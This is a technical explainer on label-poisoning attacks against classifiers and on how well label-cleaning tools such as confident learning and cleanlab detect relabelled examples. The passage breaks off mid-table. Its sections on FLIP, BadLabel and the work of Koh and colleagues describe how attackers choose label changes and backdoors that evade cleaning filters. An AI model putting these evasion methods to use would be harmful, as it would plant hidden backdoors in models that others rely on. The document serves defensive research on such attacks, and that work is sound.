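# How much mislabelling of one class data-cleaning tools can detect, and how far this limits label-poisoning attacks

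## What it means to mislabel part of a class, and to detect it

In a label poisoning attack, someone changes labels in a training set so that a model trained on it makes errors the attacker wants. In label cleaning, a routine task, an engineer runs a program that looks for wrong labels, whatever their cause, and deletes or corrects what it flags. An attacker might relabel part of one class, for instance by labelling a fifth of the dogs in an image collection as cats. If the owner cleans the collection before training on it, how practical the attack is depends on how many of the changed labels the program finds and how the remaining ones affect the model.

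A labelled training set pairs each input, such as a photograph, with one label from a fixed list of classes. A classifier maps an input to a class. The classifier is usually a neural network that computes one number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) sets this out in full. Training reduces a loss, which typically grows as the probability of the given label shrinks. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", the loss is therefore higher when the network correctly predicts "dog".

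Many labels are wrong without any attack. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán) lists poor or incomplete data, expert mistakes, disagreement between experts, and encoding errors as causes, and cites estimates that real databases contain around 5% encoding errors alone. The natural error rate is the fraction of labels that are wrong without an attack. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) also covers deliberate manipulation of training data in settings such as security, finance and online platforms, and treats poisoning attacks separately from noise processes.

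### What the errors depend on

Researchers classify mislabelling by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. In random mislabelling, the chance is the same for every example, as when a faulty script replaces one label in fifty with another class chosen at random. In class-dependent mislabelling, the chance depends only on the true class, so a table with one row per class describes it completely. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of crowdsourced image labelling, where workers confuse similar classes. In feature-dependent mislabelling, the chance also depends on the individual example. The same paper's example is medical diagnosis from images, where a difficult scan is more likely to be mislabelled than an easy one.

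Papers use different names for these types of mislabelling. The names above follow *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020), except that it calls random mislabelling "uniform". *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls the same three types "symmetric", "class-conditional" and "instance-dependent". Frénay and Kabán, borrowing from the statistics of missing data, use "at random" for errors that depend on the true class. An attacker who picks 200 dogs by lottery and relabels them as cats produces class-dependent mislabelling, though most people would call it random. If the attacker instead picks the 200 dogs that look most like cats, the mislabelling is feature-dependent.

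The type of mislabelling affects the damage as well as detection. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) gives the arithmetic for two classes. Let η be the true probability that an image shows a dog. If a fraction τ of the labels in each class flips, the probability that the image is labelled "dog" becomes (1 − 2τ)η + τ. For any τ below one half, this crosses 50% exactly where η does, so an ideal classifier fitted to the noisy labels makes the same decisions as before. If instead 20% of dogs are labelled as cats and no cats are labelled as dogs, the probability of the label "dog" is 0.8η, which reaches 50% only at η = 0.625. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly still calls an unmistakable dog a dog, because the probability of that label is 0.8, but it now classifies images with η between 0.5 and 0.625 as cats.

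### Three shares of the same mislabelling

"10% mislabelled" can mean at least three things. A hypothetical dataset has ten classes, each with 1,000 correctly labelled examples. If someone relabels 200 dogs as cats, dogs are the source class and cats the target class.

- The relabelled share, the fraction of the source class whose labels changed, is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.
- The contaminated share, the fraction of examples carrying the target label that belong elsewhere, is 200 out of 1,200, or about 17%.
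- The dataset share, changed labels as a fraction of the whole training set, is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%.

The ambiguity is worse when working from a percentage to a number of changed labels. In this dataset, a relabelled share of 10% means 100 changed labels, a contaminated share of 10% means about 111, and a dataset share of 10% means 1,000, which is every dog. The gap between the dataset share and the other two also grows with the number of classes. With a hundred classes of the same size, the original 200 changes would be a dataset share of 0.2%, although a fifth of the dogs would still be mislabelled.

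Real attacks show the same spread. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes. The attack changed 1,500 labels, a dataset share of 3%. Of the altered images, 1,416 were dogs, and 1,499 ended up with the label "cat". Since each class has 5,000 images, the relabelled share was about 28% for dogs and the contaminated share was about 23% for cats. The other 84 changes fell outside the dog class because the attack optimises over the whole training set and does not restrict its changes to one class.

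In a starker example from *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), attacks that alter images but keep their labels poison 5% of the training set, which is 50% of the target class. Most published rates are shares of the whole dataset, including the "noise rate" of Pickler and colleagues and the "poisoning rate" in the survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. A mislabelling rate is therefore nearly useless unless the reader knows whether it is a share of the class or of the dataset. Reporting it as a share of the dataset, as most papers do, makes an attack on one class sound small.

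### Noticing a change and finding the wrong labels

"Detection" has a similar problem. It can mean noticing that someone has altered a class, or it can mean finding which examples are wrong.

If the owner of the invented dataset knows that it should hold 1,000 images per class, they can detect the mislabelling by counting 800 dogs and 1,200 cats, though the count doesn't show which labels are wrong. Poyiadzi and colleagues built a statistical test for cases where nobody knows the right counts. An expert supplies anchor points, which are examples equally likely to belong to either of two classes. The tester fits a logistic regression to the given labels and computes the predicted probability of "dog" at those anchors. This should be 0.5 if the labels are clean or both classes have equal error rates, and 0.4 if 20% of dogs have been relabelled as cats. A z-test then checks whether the difference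 from 0.5 is larger than chance would produce. The test gains power with more training data, more anchors and a larger difference between the two error rates.

The test would, however, miss an attacker who relabelled equal fractions of dogs as cats and cats as dogs, because its null hypothesis is that the two error rates are equal, not that both are zero. The theory also covers only two classes, and only flips that do not depend on the individual image. Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues extended the test to a more flexible kind of regression in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023), but still called the automatic assessment of label quality before training an open research question.

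A label-cleaning method is an algorithm that looks for mislabelled training examples by scoring how likely each example's label is to be wrong. In Pickler and colleagues' formulation, the method flags every example that scores at or above a threshold. Confident learning, a widely used method, uses a classifier's predicted probabilities.

An owner who has only noticed a change in a class can reject the delivery, pay for fresh labels for the whole class, or go without the class. To delete only the bad examples, the owner has to find them. Security papers often use "detect" in the sense of noticing. Abbasi and colleagues, for example, define it as deciding whether a dataset or a trained model contains a backdoor. We can infer little from that kind of success about how many wrong labels a cleaning pass would remove.

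### Measuring how much a method finds

Suppose a method ranks all 10,000 examples of the invented dataset from most to least suspicious, and the defender deletes from the top. The removal budget is the number of examples the defender is willing to delete. Recall is the fraction of the 200 wrong labels that the method flags, and precision is the fraction of flags that are wrong labels. An invented but fairly typical ranking might give this:

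| Removal budget | Wrong labels deleted | Correct labels deleted | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% | 30% |
| 500 | 120 | 380 | 60% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 180 | 820 | 90% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 100% | 10% |

Recall and precision are equal in the top row because the budget equals the number of wrong labels. Pickler and colleagues compare methods at this budget and report the false-negative rate, which is one minus recall, or 70% here. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a defender can't set the budget this way because nobody outside a laboratory knows how many labels are wrong.

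Recall also depends on how the defender divides deletions among classes. Dey and Islam first had SPECTRE, a detector that fits a separate statistical model to each class, delete the 2,728 most suspicious images across all of CIFAR-10. SPECTRE's scores are not comparable between classes, and 2,372 of the deletions were outside the contaminated class. Recall was 23%, but the same number of deletions inside that class would have raised it to 80%. A defender who does not know which class is contaminated has to delete a quota of images from every class to get that benefit.

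Two measures summarise a whole ranking without fixing a budget. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) is roughly the precision averaged over the positions of the wrong labels in the ranking. A random ranking's AUPRC equals the fraction of labels that are wrong, which is 0.02 in this dataset.

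If the wrong labels are spread evenly within each stretch of the table, the ranking has an AUROC of about 0.96 and an AUPRC of about 0.24. The AUROC is high because 8,000 correct labels rank below every wrong one, and each of them raises the score even though the defender never gets that far down the list. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1 in the dataset, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than hits. To catch 90% of the wrong labels, the method flags only 8.4% of the correct ones, but that is 820 of the 9,800 correct examples, against 180 wrong ones. With 20 wrong labels instead of 200 and the same error rates, precision at that point would fall from 18% to about 2%, while AUROC would stay the same.

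This happens with real rankings. On the dog-to-cat attack described above, Dey and Islam scored each image by how many of its nearest neighbours had a different label, and got an AUROC of 0.967 and an AUPRC of 0.348. They found the neighbours with a frozen encoder, a pretrained network that turns images into features without using the labels being checked. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, gives a simulated example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision (the usual estimate of AUPRC) of 0.32.

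McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that AUROC counts every ranking mistake equally while AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. They argue that the choice of metric should depend on which errors do the most harm, however rare the positives are. If the main harm is deleting good data, mistakes near the top should get more weight. If a few surviving wrong labels are enough for an attack to succeed, the most harmful mistakes are the wrong labels far down the list, which AUPRC weights least. Recall at a stated budget is easier to interpret than AUROC or AUPRC, provided the number of correct labels lost is reported with it.

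### Attacks that change labels, and who can mount them

A dirty-label attack is a poisoning attack in which some training labels are deliberately wrong. Some of these attacks target ordinary inputs. For example, the attacker may want the model to classify dogs, or one particular dog, as cats. Others plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger, and then makes an error the attacker chose. In the classic backdoor attack, the attacker stamps the trigger onto some training images and relabels them. A label-only backdoor changes labels but not images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that this can work even though the trigger never appears in the training data. Their attack, FLIP, is the one used in Dey and Islam's experiments.

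In a clean-label attack, by contrast, the attacker alters inputs but keeps their labels correct, so a program that looks for wrong labels has none to find.

The usual measure of a dirty-label attack is its attack success rate, the fraction of the attacker's chosen test inputs on which the trained model makes the intended error. The baseline can be above zero. A model that Dey and Islam trained on entirely clean labels still classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, compared with 0.1% for trucks classified as deer.

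In a defence-aware attack, also called an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the cleaning method when choosing how to change the labels. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies these as white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Dey and Islam gave their attacker the defender's encoder and scoring code, but let it choose only which labels to change, not what to change them to. They therefore present their results as a lower bound on what a defence-aware attacker can do.

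Jha and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could tamper with labels. One is through crowdsourced annotation platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers labelled the more than 14 million images of ImageNet by hand. Anyone willing can join the anonymous pool of workers on such platforms, and honest workers already make enough mistakes, they argue, that a colluding group could hide among them. The other is through knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing teacher model, so whoever controls the teacher controls the labels. A company that sells labelling services has similar control over the labels it delivers. A single annotator can change only the labels in the batch the platform assigns, but FLIP in its basic form ranks the whole training set before picking which labels to change, so an attacker would need to control a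 vendor, a teacher model or a fair number of colluding accounts.

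## Three views on whether data cleaning makes relabelling attacks impractical

An attacker who controls enough labels still has to get the changes past any cleaning the data's owner does before training. Researchers disagree about how hard that is. Some think wrong labels are conspicuous enough for a routine check to expose the attack. Others think an attacker can pick a small number of changes that the check will miss. A smaller group thinks it depends on which two classes the attacker wants to confuse and on how the trained model behaves afterwards. Most of these researchers state their position only in passing, as the reason for building a new attack or defence.

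### The optimistic view: wrong labels are conspicuous

In a dirty-label attack, the model learns the attacker's error from mismatches between inputs and labels, which label-cleaning methods also search for. Abbasi and colleagues therefore call dirty-label attacks "often the easiest family to detect". They recommend starting with automated filters that look for a separate cluster among examples with the same label. Confident learning and influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects the model, then rank the suspicious examples for a person to review. Nearest-neighbour checks help confirm individual cases.

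The classic version of the argument comes from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. The standard backdoor attack uses randomly chosen images, so if the attacker's label is "bird", most of them are visibly not birds. Nobody can check every image in a large dataset, so a filter has to select some for human review. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on a small trusted set, computed its loss on every image in a poisoned training set, and inspected the images with the highest loss. Several were plainly mislabelled. The filter was deliberately crude, and an attacker might learn to evade it, but they argue that the poisoned images would still be outliers, so a better filter would probably flag them for review anyway. An earlier version of the paper, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, also held that fairly rudimentary filtering can detect such images.

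On this argument, a filter that misses most of the wrong labels can still be useful, because a few blatant ones may make the owner suspicious of the whole delivery. The same reasoning applies to text. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the example of a tweet full of hate speech labelled as containing none. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, also says that people who inspect mislabelled poison are likely to notice it, and *Narcissus* (2022) treats labels that look correct as essential for getting past human inspection.

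An attacker still has two options. One is to change very few labels. A filter that looks for a cluster of poisoned examples works only if there are enough of them to form one, and Abbasi and colleagues concede that attacks with extremely low poisoning rates can get past some defences. But changing fewer labels usually also makes the attack weaker.

The attacker's other option is a clean-label attack, but Turner and colleagues explain why this is harder. If a truck with the trigger is labelled "deer", only the trigger supports the label, so the model learns it. A model trained on a real deer with the trigger can use the deer's ordinary features instead, so it is less likely to learn the trigger. The attacker therefore has to make the deer harder for the model to recognise while keeping it recognisable to people. Turner and colleagues did this by blending images towards another class with a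 generative model, or by adding small perturbations computed to raise a classifier's loss.

Both methods require access to the images, which a crowd worker who only supplies labels does not have. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks also generally need to poison more examples and succeed less often. They may be becoming more efficient, though. Kirci and Gursoy improved clean-label attacks on text by putting the trigger into examples that were already difficult for a model, and *Narcissus* reports a successful attack that alters a very small part of the target class and needs only representative examples from that class. If clean-label attacks become efficient enough, label cleaning would still stop people who control only labels, but anyone who could edit the inputs would switch to clean-label attacks.

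*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives a different reason for attackers to use correct labels, which is that they often cannot change labels supplied by human annotators or trusted pipelines. This assumption is sensible for an attacker who uploads pictures to the web, but it does not hold when the attacker is the annotator.

Several of these papers build clean-label attacks, which gives their writers a reason to describe wrong labels as a liability for the attacker, and most of the papers assert this without testing it. Turner and colleagues did test it, but against an attacker who chose images at random and stamped a visible pattern on them. In a label-only backdoor the images carry no trigger, so a dog labelled "cat" looks to a reviewer just like an honest mistake. Abbasi and colleagues concede that many poisoned examples may escape detection in large, noisy or weakly curated datasets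 and still support a highly effective attack. Turner and colleagues also concede that the detection methods of the time had no formal guarantees and might fail against a defence-aware attacker.

### The sceptical view: attackers choose changes that cleaning misses

Jha and colleagues wrote their paper on FLIP to dispel what they call a "false sense of security" among developers who control their own images and take only the labels from outside. Part of their argument is that FLIP needs to change only a few percent of a dataset's labels. In their view, fewer changes make the attack easier to carry out, because the attacker has to control less of the dataset. A small attack is also easier to hide among honest workers' mistakes, which weakens the optimists' argument that a few blatant errors would give it away, especially if the dataset is noisy.

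The case also rests on the attacker choosing which labels to change. With FLIP, the attacker trains a model on images that carry the trigger and saves its parameters at intervals. The attacker then looks for labels that, when paired with the unaltered images, make a training step move the parameters in nearly the same direction as a step on the triggered images. Each of these labels is a set of probabilities over the classes. FLIP ranks the images by how strongly the probabilities favour a wrong class over the right one, and changes the labels of the highest-ranked images. The resulting selection can be very different from the random one that Turner and colleagues used to test their filter.

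Jha and colleagues make a similar point about knowledge distillation. Some researchers had treated it as a defence because a student model taught by an ordinary backdoored teacher on clean images did not pick up the backdoor. A variant called softFLIP gets around this by designing the teacher's output probabilities to give the student the backdoor.

The basic form of FLIP does not take the cleaning method into account. Many methods for coping with wrong labels assume that a network fits correctly labelled examples first, so wrong labels have higher loss early in training. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) attacks this assumption. The attack trains a network on correct labels and records during training how badly each possible label fits each image. It then selects the images for which some wrong label fits especially badly, and gives each image its worst-fitting label. These images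 lie far from the boundaries between classes and form clusters, and a new network fits their wrong labels before it fits the correct labels. The losses of right and wrong labels soon become nearly indistinguishable. Many of the wrong labels would presumably look absurd to a person, but a filter based on loss would not flag them for inspection.

The most general argument comes from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They spell out the intuition behind cleaning: data that resembles clean data will not change the model much, so harmful data has to look different. Their attacks are counterexamples. Anomaly detectors work well on errors that arise independently of one another, they argue, but an attacker can coordinate. They show how for several kinds of filter:

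- A nearest-neighbour filter deletes points that are far from all others. The attacker places several poisoned points close together, so that each one has near neighbours.
- A filter that measures the distance from a class average hardly reacts to a few extra points. The attacker computes which points would pass it and searches among those for the ones that do the most damage.
- A loss filter deletes points that the trained model fits badly. The attacker picks "decoy" parameters, which fit the training data well but do badly on test data, and then chooses poisoned points that fit the decoy. A model trained on these points ends up close to the decoy, so their loss is low.

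Koh and colleagues also argue that defenders should assume that attackers know the defence, and that testing a defence only against basic attacks can make it seem stronger than it is.

It is less clear how far this applies to relabelling. Koh and colleagues let the attacker add new points almost anywhere, whereas someone who only changes labels has to use the images already in the dataset. They studied only linear classifiers with two classes, and only automated filters, so a poisoned point might still look odd to an expert. Clustering may also help a relabelling attack, since Dey and Islam point out that changed labels in the same region of feature space begin to hide one another from a neighbour check. However, Koh and colleagues found that none of the earlier attacks they tried got past the filters, as an optimist would have predicted.

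The other sceptics' evidence has limits too. BadLabel is designed to ruin a model's accuracy in general rather than to make it confuse two chosen classes, and Zhang and colleagues illustrate it at far higher dataset shares than FLIP uses. They also offer a remedy, which is to nudge all the labels in the direction that increases the loss. The loss rises more for the wrong labels than for the correct ones, so the two groups separate again. The paper that introduced FLIP tested three existing defences, found that SPECTRE worked, and recommended it. Dey and Islam admit that they began their project believing existing defences were inadequate against FLIP, and dropped that belief only when they went back to the original paper.

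### The case-by-case view: the limit depends on the classes

Dey and Islam think no single percentage of wrong labels marks the limit of what cleaning can handle. A truck relabelled as a deer looks like no deer in the dataset, whereas some dogs look so much like cats that the label "cat" would seem normal. An attacker who changed the same number of labels by the same method would therefore be much more likely to be detected when relabelling trucks as deer than when relabelling those dogs as cats.

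They measure this with what they call the stealthy-flip pool. For each dog image, they find the nearest neighbours in a frozen encoder's features and count how many are labelled "cat". If at least half are, the dog could be relabelled "cat" without a neighbour check flagging it, so it belongs to the pool. The count requires no attack or training run. Among CIFAR-10 class pairs, the pool is largest for dogs relabelled as cats and empty for trucks relabelled as deer. Cleaning removed the attack completely for trucks relabelled as deer, but only partly for three pairs whose pools were not empty.

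This is the most specific prediction from any of the three groups, but the evidence for it is thin. Dey and Islam trained models for only one pair with an empty pool, and among the other three pairs, pool size did not predict how much of the attack survived. An exact count also requires clean labels, which the owner of a suspect dataset does not have, so they would have to estimate the count from the labels they were given.

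The answer also depends on where the detector gets its features. A network trained on the altered labels has learned to fit them, so it is poor at detecting them. Dey and Islam found that the same checks did far better on features from a frozen encoder, which had been pretrained on web images that resemble CIFAR-10. They did not test medical scans or satellite images, where the encoder might not group similar examples together.

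Dey and Islam would also judge a defence by the model it produces rather than by recall, because the model is what the owner cares about. Their test is to delete the examples the method flags, retrain, and measure the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary inputs. In some of their comparisons, the method with the better detection score produced the worse model. If that is common, we cannot use recall to determine whether an attack is practical, and both sides of the argument about how conspicuous wrong labels are have measured the wrong thing.

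Certified defences work without detecting mislabelled data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) builds on a technique that averages a classifier's decisions over random changes to its input, with a proof that no change within a certain distance can reverse the averaged decision. For label flipping, the input is the set of training labels, and the distance depends on how many labels the attacker changes. If the attacker changes few enough, the guarantee holds without the defender knowing which labels are wrong or how the attacker chose them. Here too, there is no single percentage of changed labels that the defence can tolerate, because the permitted distance depends on how one-sided the averaged decision is, which varies between test inputs.

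### Four questions on which the views part

The three groups are partly talking about different attackers, but they also expect different answers to questions that experiments or proofs can address.

1. How much ordinary mislabelling do cleaning methods find? Optimists need recall to be high at a removal budget that an owner would accept, and on the mistakes that annotators really make as well as on random ones. If the methods miss many honest confusions between similar classes, an attacker can imitate those.

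2. Which wrong labels can no detector find? Dey and Islam's argument implies that these are concentrated where classes overlap, so that some pairs of classes offer an attacker plenty of room and others none. The labels in BadLabel are a different matter: a filter based on loss misses them, but a person or a better filter might not.

3. How many labels does an attack have to change? Sceptics need the number to be small compared with the natural error rate, or with the number of changes that escape detection. If an attacker has to relabel a large part of the source class, the owner may notice from the class counts alone.

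4. Does removing most of the wrong labels disarm the attack? Optimists tend to assume that the damage shrinks along with the number of wrong labels left in the data. If a small remainder is enough to keep the backdoor working, even very high recall may not protect the model, but if the attack collapses below some minimum number, a mediocre detector could be good enough.

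## How standard label-cleaning methods work

No label-cleaning method has access to the true labels. Each one builds a reference from the dataset itself, such as a model's predictions or the labels of similar examples, and flags an example whose label disagrees with it. The wrong labels are in the dataset too, so they also affect the reference, and many of the methods' failures come from this. The four common families differ in what they read and what they assume:

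| Family | What it reads | Reference for each label | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident learning | Class probabilities from a model that did not train on the example | The average probability for each class | The chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class |
| Loss or margin averaged over training | The outputs of a network during ordinary training on all the given labels | The network's own predictions, epoch by epoch | Networks fit correct labels before wrong ones |
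| Neighbour votes | Features from an encoder, and the labels of nearby examples | The labels of the most similar examples | Similar examples share a true class, and most of their labels are right |
| Distance to class averages | Features from an encoder | The average feature vector of each labelled class | Each class forms one compact group |

### Confident learning

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) describe a method that first estimates how many examples of each class carry each wrong label, then selects the examples most likely to be mislabelled. They released it as cleanlab, an open-source Python package.

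The method needs the given labels and a predicted probability of every class for every example. Any classifier can supply the probabilities, but they should be out-of-sample, meaning the classifier did not train on the example it is scoring. A network that trained on a dog labelled "cat" may have memorised the label and predict "cat" with near certainty, so the method misses the error. The usual solution is cross-validation. Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, trained a network on three, used it to predict the fourth, and repeated this until every example had a prediction. A model pretrained on other data also works. Northcutt and colleagues used one on WebVision, a collection of more than a million web images in 1,000 classes, and finding the suspect labels took three minutes on a laptop.

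The next step is to set a threshold for each class. Write p_j(x) for the predicted probability that example x carries label j. The threshold t_j is the average of that probability over the examples that do carry label j:

t_j = (sum of p_j(x) over examples labelled j) ÷ (number of examples labelled j)

The thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. If a network overestimates the dog probability of every image, t_dog rises, and an image needs a higher dog probability to count as a dog.

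The method then guesses each example's true class by choosing the most probable class among those that reach their thresholds. If no class reaches its threshold, the method leaves the example out of the count. It records the counts in a table called the confident joint, where C[i][j] is the number of examples labelled i whose guessed class is j. Diagonal entries count labels that look right, and all other entries count suspected errors.

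Because some examples drop out, a row of the table can add up to less than the number of examples with that label. Calibration scales each row back up and turns the counts into shares of the whole dataset:

Q[i][j] = (C[i][j] ÷ total of row i) × (number labelled i ÷ number of examples)

Northcutt and colleagues illustrate this with dogs, foxes and cows. In the table row for images labelled "dog", they count 100 dogs, 40 foxes and 20 cows, so a quarter of the images counted there are suspected foxes. Since 40% of the dataset is labelled "dog", foxes labelled "dog" make up an estimated 10% of it. MIT CSAIL's *Label Errors and Confident Learning* explains a simplified version of the method, in which the owner of a 100-image dataset would then mark the 10 images labelled "dog" with the highest fox probability.

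The paper compares five rules for choosing what to delete:

- The baseline deletes every example whose most probable class differs from its label. It ignores the thresholds and the counts.
- The default rule deletes the examples in the off-diagonal entries of the confident joint.
- "Prune by class" adds up the estimated errors among the examples labelled i, and deletes that many of them, starting with the lowest p_i(x).
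- "Prune by noise rate" works on one pair of classes at a time. Out of n examples in all, it deletes n × Q[i][j] of those labelled i, starting with the largest gap between p_j(x) and p_i(x).
- The most cautious rule deletes only the examples that both kinds of pruning select.

The owner deletes the flagged examples and retrains the model, weighting the loss in each class to make up for the deletions. If an attacker had relabelled 20% of the dog images and cleaning removed exactly those, each remaining dog image would count 1.25 times as much in the loss.

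### Confident learning on randomly relabelled dogs

Suppose an attacker relabels a random share r of the dogs as cats in the invented dataset, which has 1,000 images in each of ten classes. Suppose also that no dog looks like a cat, and that the model's predicted probabilities are ideal in Northcutt and colleagues' sense, meaning that they equal the true rates at which each class receives each label. The model recognises dogs, but a fraction r of the dogs in its training data are labelled "cat", so it gives every dog, relabelled or not, a probability of 1 − r for "dog" and r for "cat". It gives every cat a probability of 1 for "cat".

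All the images labelled "dog" really are dogs, so t_dog = 1 − r. The images labelled "cat" are 1,000 cats with a cat probability of 1 and 1,000r dogs with a cat probability of r, so

t_cat = (1,000 + 1,000r²) ÷ (1,000 + 1,000r) = (1 + r²) ÷ (1 + r)

At r = 0.2, a dog relabelled as a cat has probabilities of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". The thresholds are 0.8 for "dog" and about 0.87 for "cat", so it reaches only the dog threshold, and the confident joint counts it as a dog and flags its label. The baseline rule also flags it, because "dog" is the most probable class.

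At r = 0.6 the two rules give different results. A relabelled dog now has probabilities of 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat", against thresholds of 0.4 and 0.85. It still reaches only the dog threshold, so the confident joint counts it as a dog. The baseline misses all 600 wrong labels because the most probable class, "cat", matches the label. With ideal probabilities, a relabelled dog's cat probability, r, stays below t_cat as long as some dogs keep their label (r < 1), so the confident joint would find every wrong label.

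### The tie at the dog threshold

That result is fragile because a relabelled dog's probability exactly equals the dog threshold. Northcutt and colleagues prove several theorems about when the confident joint finds all the wrong labels and no others, but none of them allows for any error when there is a tie like this.

Their simplest theorem requires ideal probabilities and two conditions on the mislabelling. First, examples of each class must keep their correct label more often than they receive any particular wrong one, which for the dogs means that r is below 0.5. Second, each label must be more likely for its own class than for any other, so cats must be more likely than dogs to be labelled "cat". At r = 0.6 the dogs violate the first condition. A corollary drops that condition if no example reaches two thresholds, and here none does. The corollary also holds if the model rescales or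 shifts all its probabilities for one class, because that class's threshold changes with them.

Another theorem allows a different error for every example, provided no error moves a probability across its threshold. In the paper's illustration, a dog mislabelled as a fox has an ideal dog probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, so errors smaller than 0.1 do no harm, but our relabelled dogs have no such margin.

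A real network's probability estimates scatter. Relabelled and untouched dogs get the same spread of estimates, because the attacker chose which dogs to relabel at random and the network never trained on the image it is scoring. If the scatter is symmetric, about half of the relabelled dogs fall below the dog threshold, which is the average estimate for the untouched dogs. Those whose cat probability is also below the cat threshold drop out of the count, so the method doesn't flag them.

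At r = 0.6, that would mean finding 300 of the 600 mislabelled dogs. The row for the label "cat" would hold 1,000 cats and 300 dogs. Calibration scales this row up to the 1,600 images with that label, which raises the estimate of mislabelled dogs to 369. Pruning by noise rate would then delete 369 images, equal to only 62% of the 600 mislabelled dogs.

The loss is usually smaller in practice. Network probabilities tend to cluster near the top of their range, with a long tail of lower values that pulls the average down, so more than half of the dogs score above it. In tests on CIFAR-10, confident learning found well over half of the wrong labels.

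Mislabelling in the opposite direction also helps. Suppose that r is 0.2 and 5% of the cats are labelled "dog". Those cats have very low dog probabilities, which lower t_dog from 0.8 to about 0.76, so a dog's probability can be slightly below 0.8 and still reach the threshold. If the only mislabelling is from dog to cat, t_dog stays at 0.8 and the dogs don't have this margin.

All these theorems also assume class-dependent mislabelling, and an attacker can break that assumption without relabelling more dogs. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 dogs belong to one recognisable breed, and the attacker relabels 200 of those and no others. That is still 20% of all the dogs, but a model that recognises the breed learns to give it a cat probability of 0.8. The thresholds come out at 0.95 for dogs and about 0.97 for cats. A relabelled dog has a dog probability of 0.2 and a cat probability of 0.8, so it reaches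 neither threshold, and the confident joint flags none of the 200. Calibration can't help, because the row contains no suspected errors to scale up. If the attacker had chosen the 200 dogs at random and the probabilities were equally accurate, the method would have found them all.

### Where cleanlab departs from the paper

Cleanlab's *filter* documentation page lists seven rules for flagging examples. The default is pruning by noise rate, whereas Northcutt and colleagues prefer the confident joint itself. Another difference, which appears in Cleanlab's source code but not on the page, is that five of the seven rules drop a flag if the model's most probable class equals the given label.

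The other two rules rank examples either by the model's probability for the given label or by that probability minus the highest probability of any other label, and flag the lowest-ranked examples. The code doesn't apply the dropping step to these two rules, but it takes the number of examples to flag from Cleanlab's estimate of the number of errors, which already excludes examples where the model's prediction matches the given label.

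For a relabelled dog at r = 0.6, the most probable class is "cat". With ideal probabilities, none of cleanlab's seven rules would therefore flag any of the 600, even though the confident joint in the paper finds them all. The step that drops these flags presumably exists to spare correct labels, and it does little harm here because anyone who checks the class counts would notice 400 dogs and 1,600 cats. It could do more harm when an attacker has relabelled most of one breed, since the model's most probable class for that breed also matches the wrong labels, but the class counts look much less suspicious.

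### Loss and logit margin averaged over training

With cross-validation, the owner has to train several networks before cleaning the data. An approach that takes less compute is to train one network on the whole dataset and record its loss on each example during training. This works if mislabelled examples keep a high loss for longer than correctly labelled ones.

Pickler and colleagues describe methods of this kind as a measure of disagreement combined with a way of summarising it over epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. One measure is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y(x), where y is the given label. Another is the logit margin. Logits are the raw numbers z_k that the network computes for each class before the softmax, and the margin is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the given label:

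margin = (largest z_k with k ≠ y) − z_y

A positive margin means that the network gives some other class a higher score than the labelled class. Under softmax, the margin also equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities.

The loss depends only on the probability of the given label, while the margin also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other classes. Suppose a blurry but correctly labelled cat has a cat probability of 0.2, with the remaining 0.8 spread evenly over nine other classes. A dog relabelled as a cat also has a cat probability of 0.2, but the remaining 0.8 is all on "dog". Both images have a loss of 1.61, but the margin is −0.81 for the cat and 1.39 for the dog, so a ranking by margin puts the mislabelled dog well above the blurry cat.

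How to combine the epochs matters because a network may eventually memorise every label. In this invented example with two classes, the network ends up equally sure of both labels:

| Image labelled "cat" | Cat probability in epochs 1 to 5 | Loss in the last epoch | Mean loss | Margin from averaged probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relabelled dog | 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.80, 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.17 |
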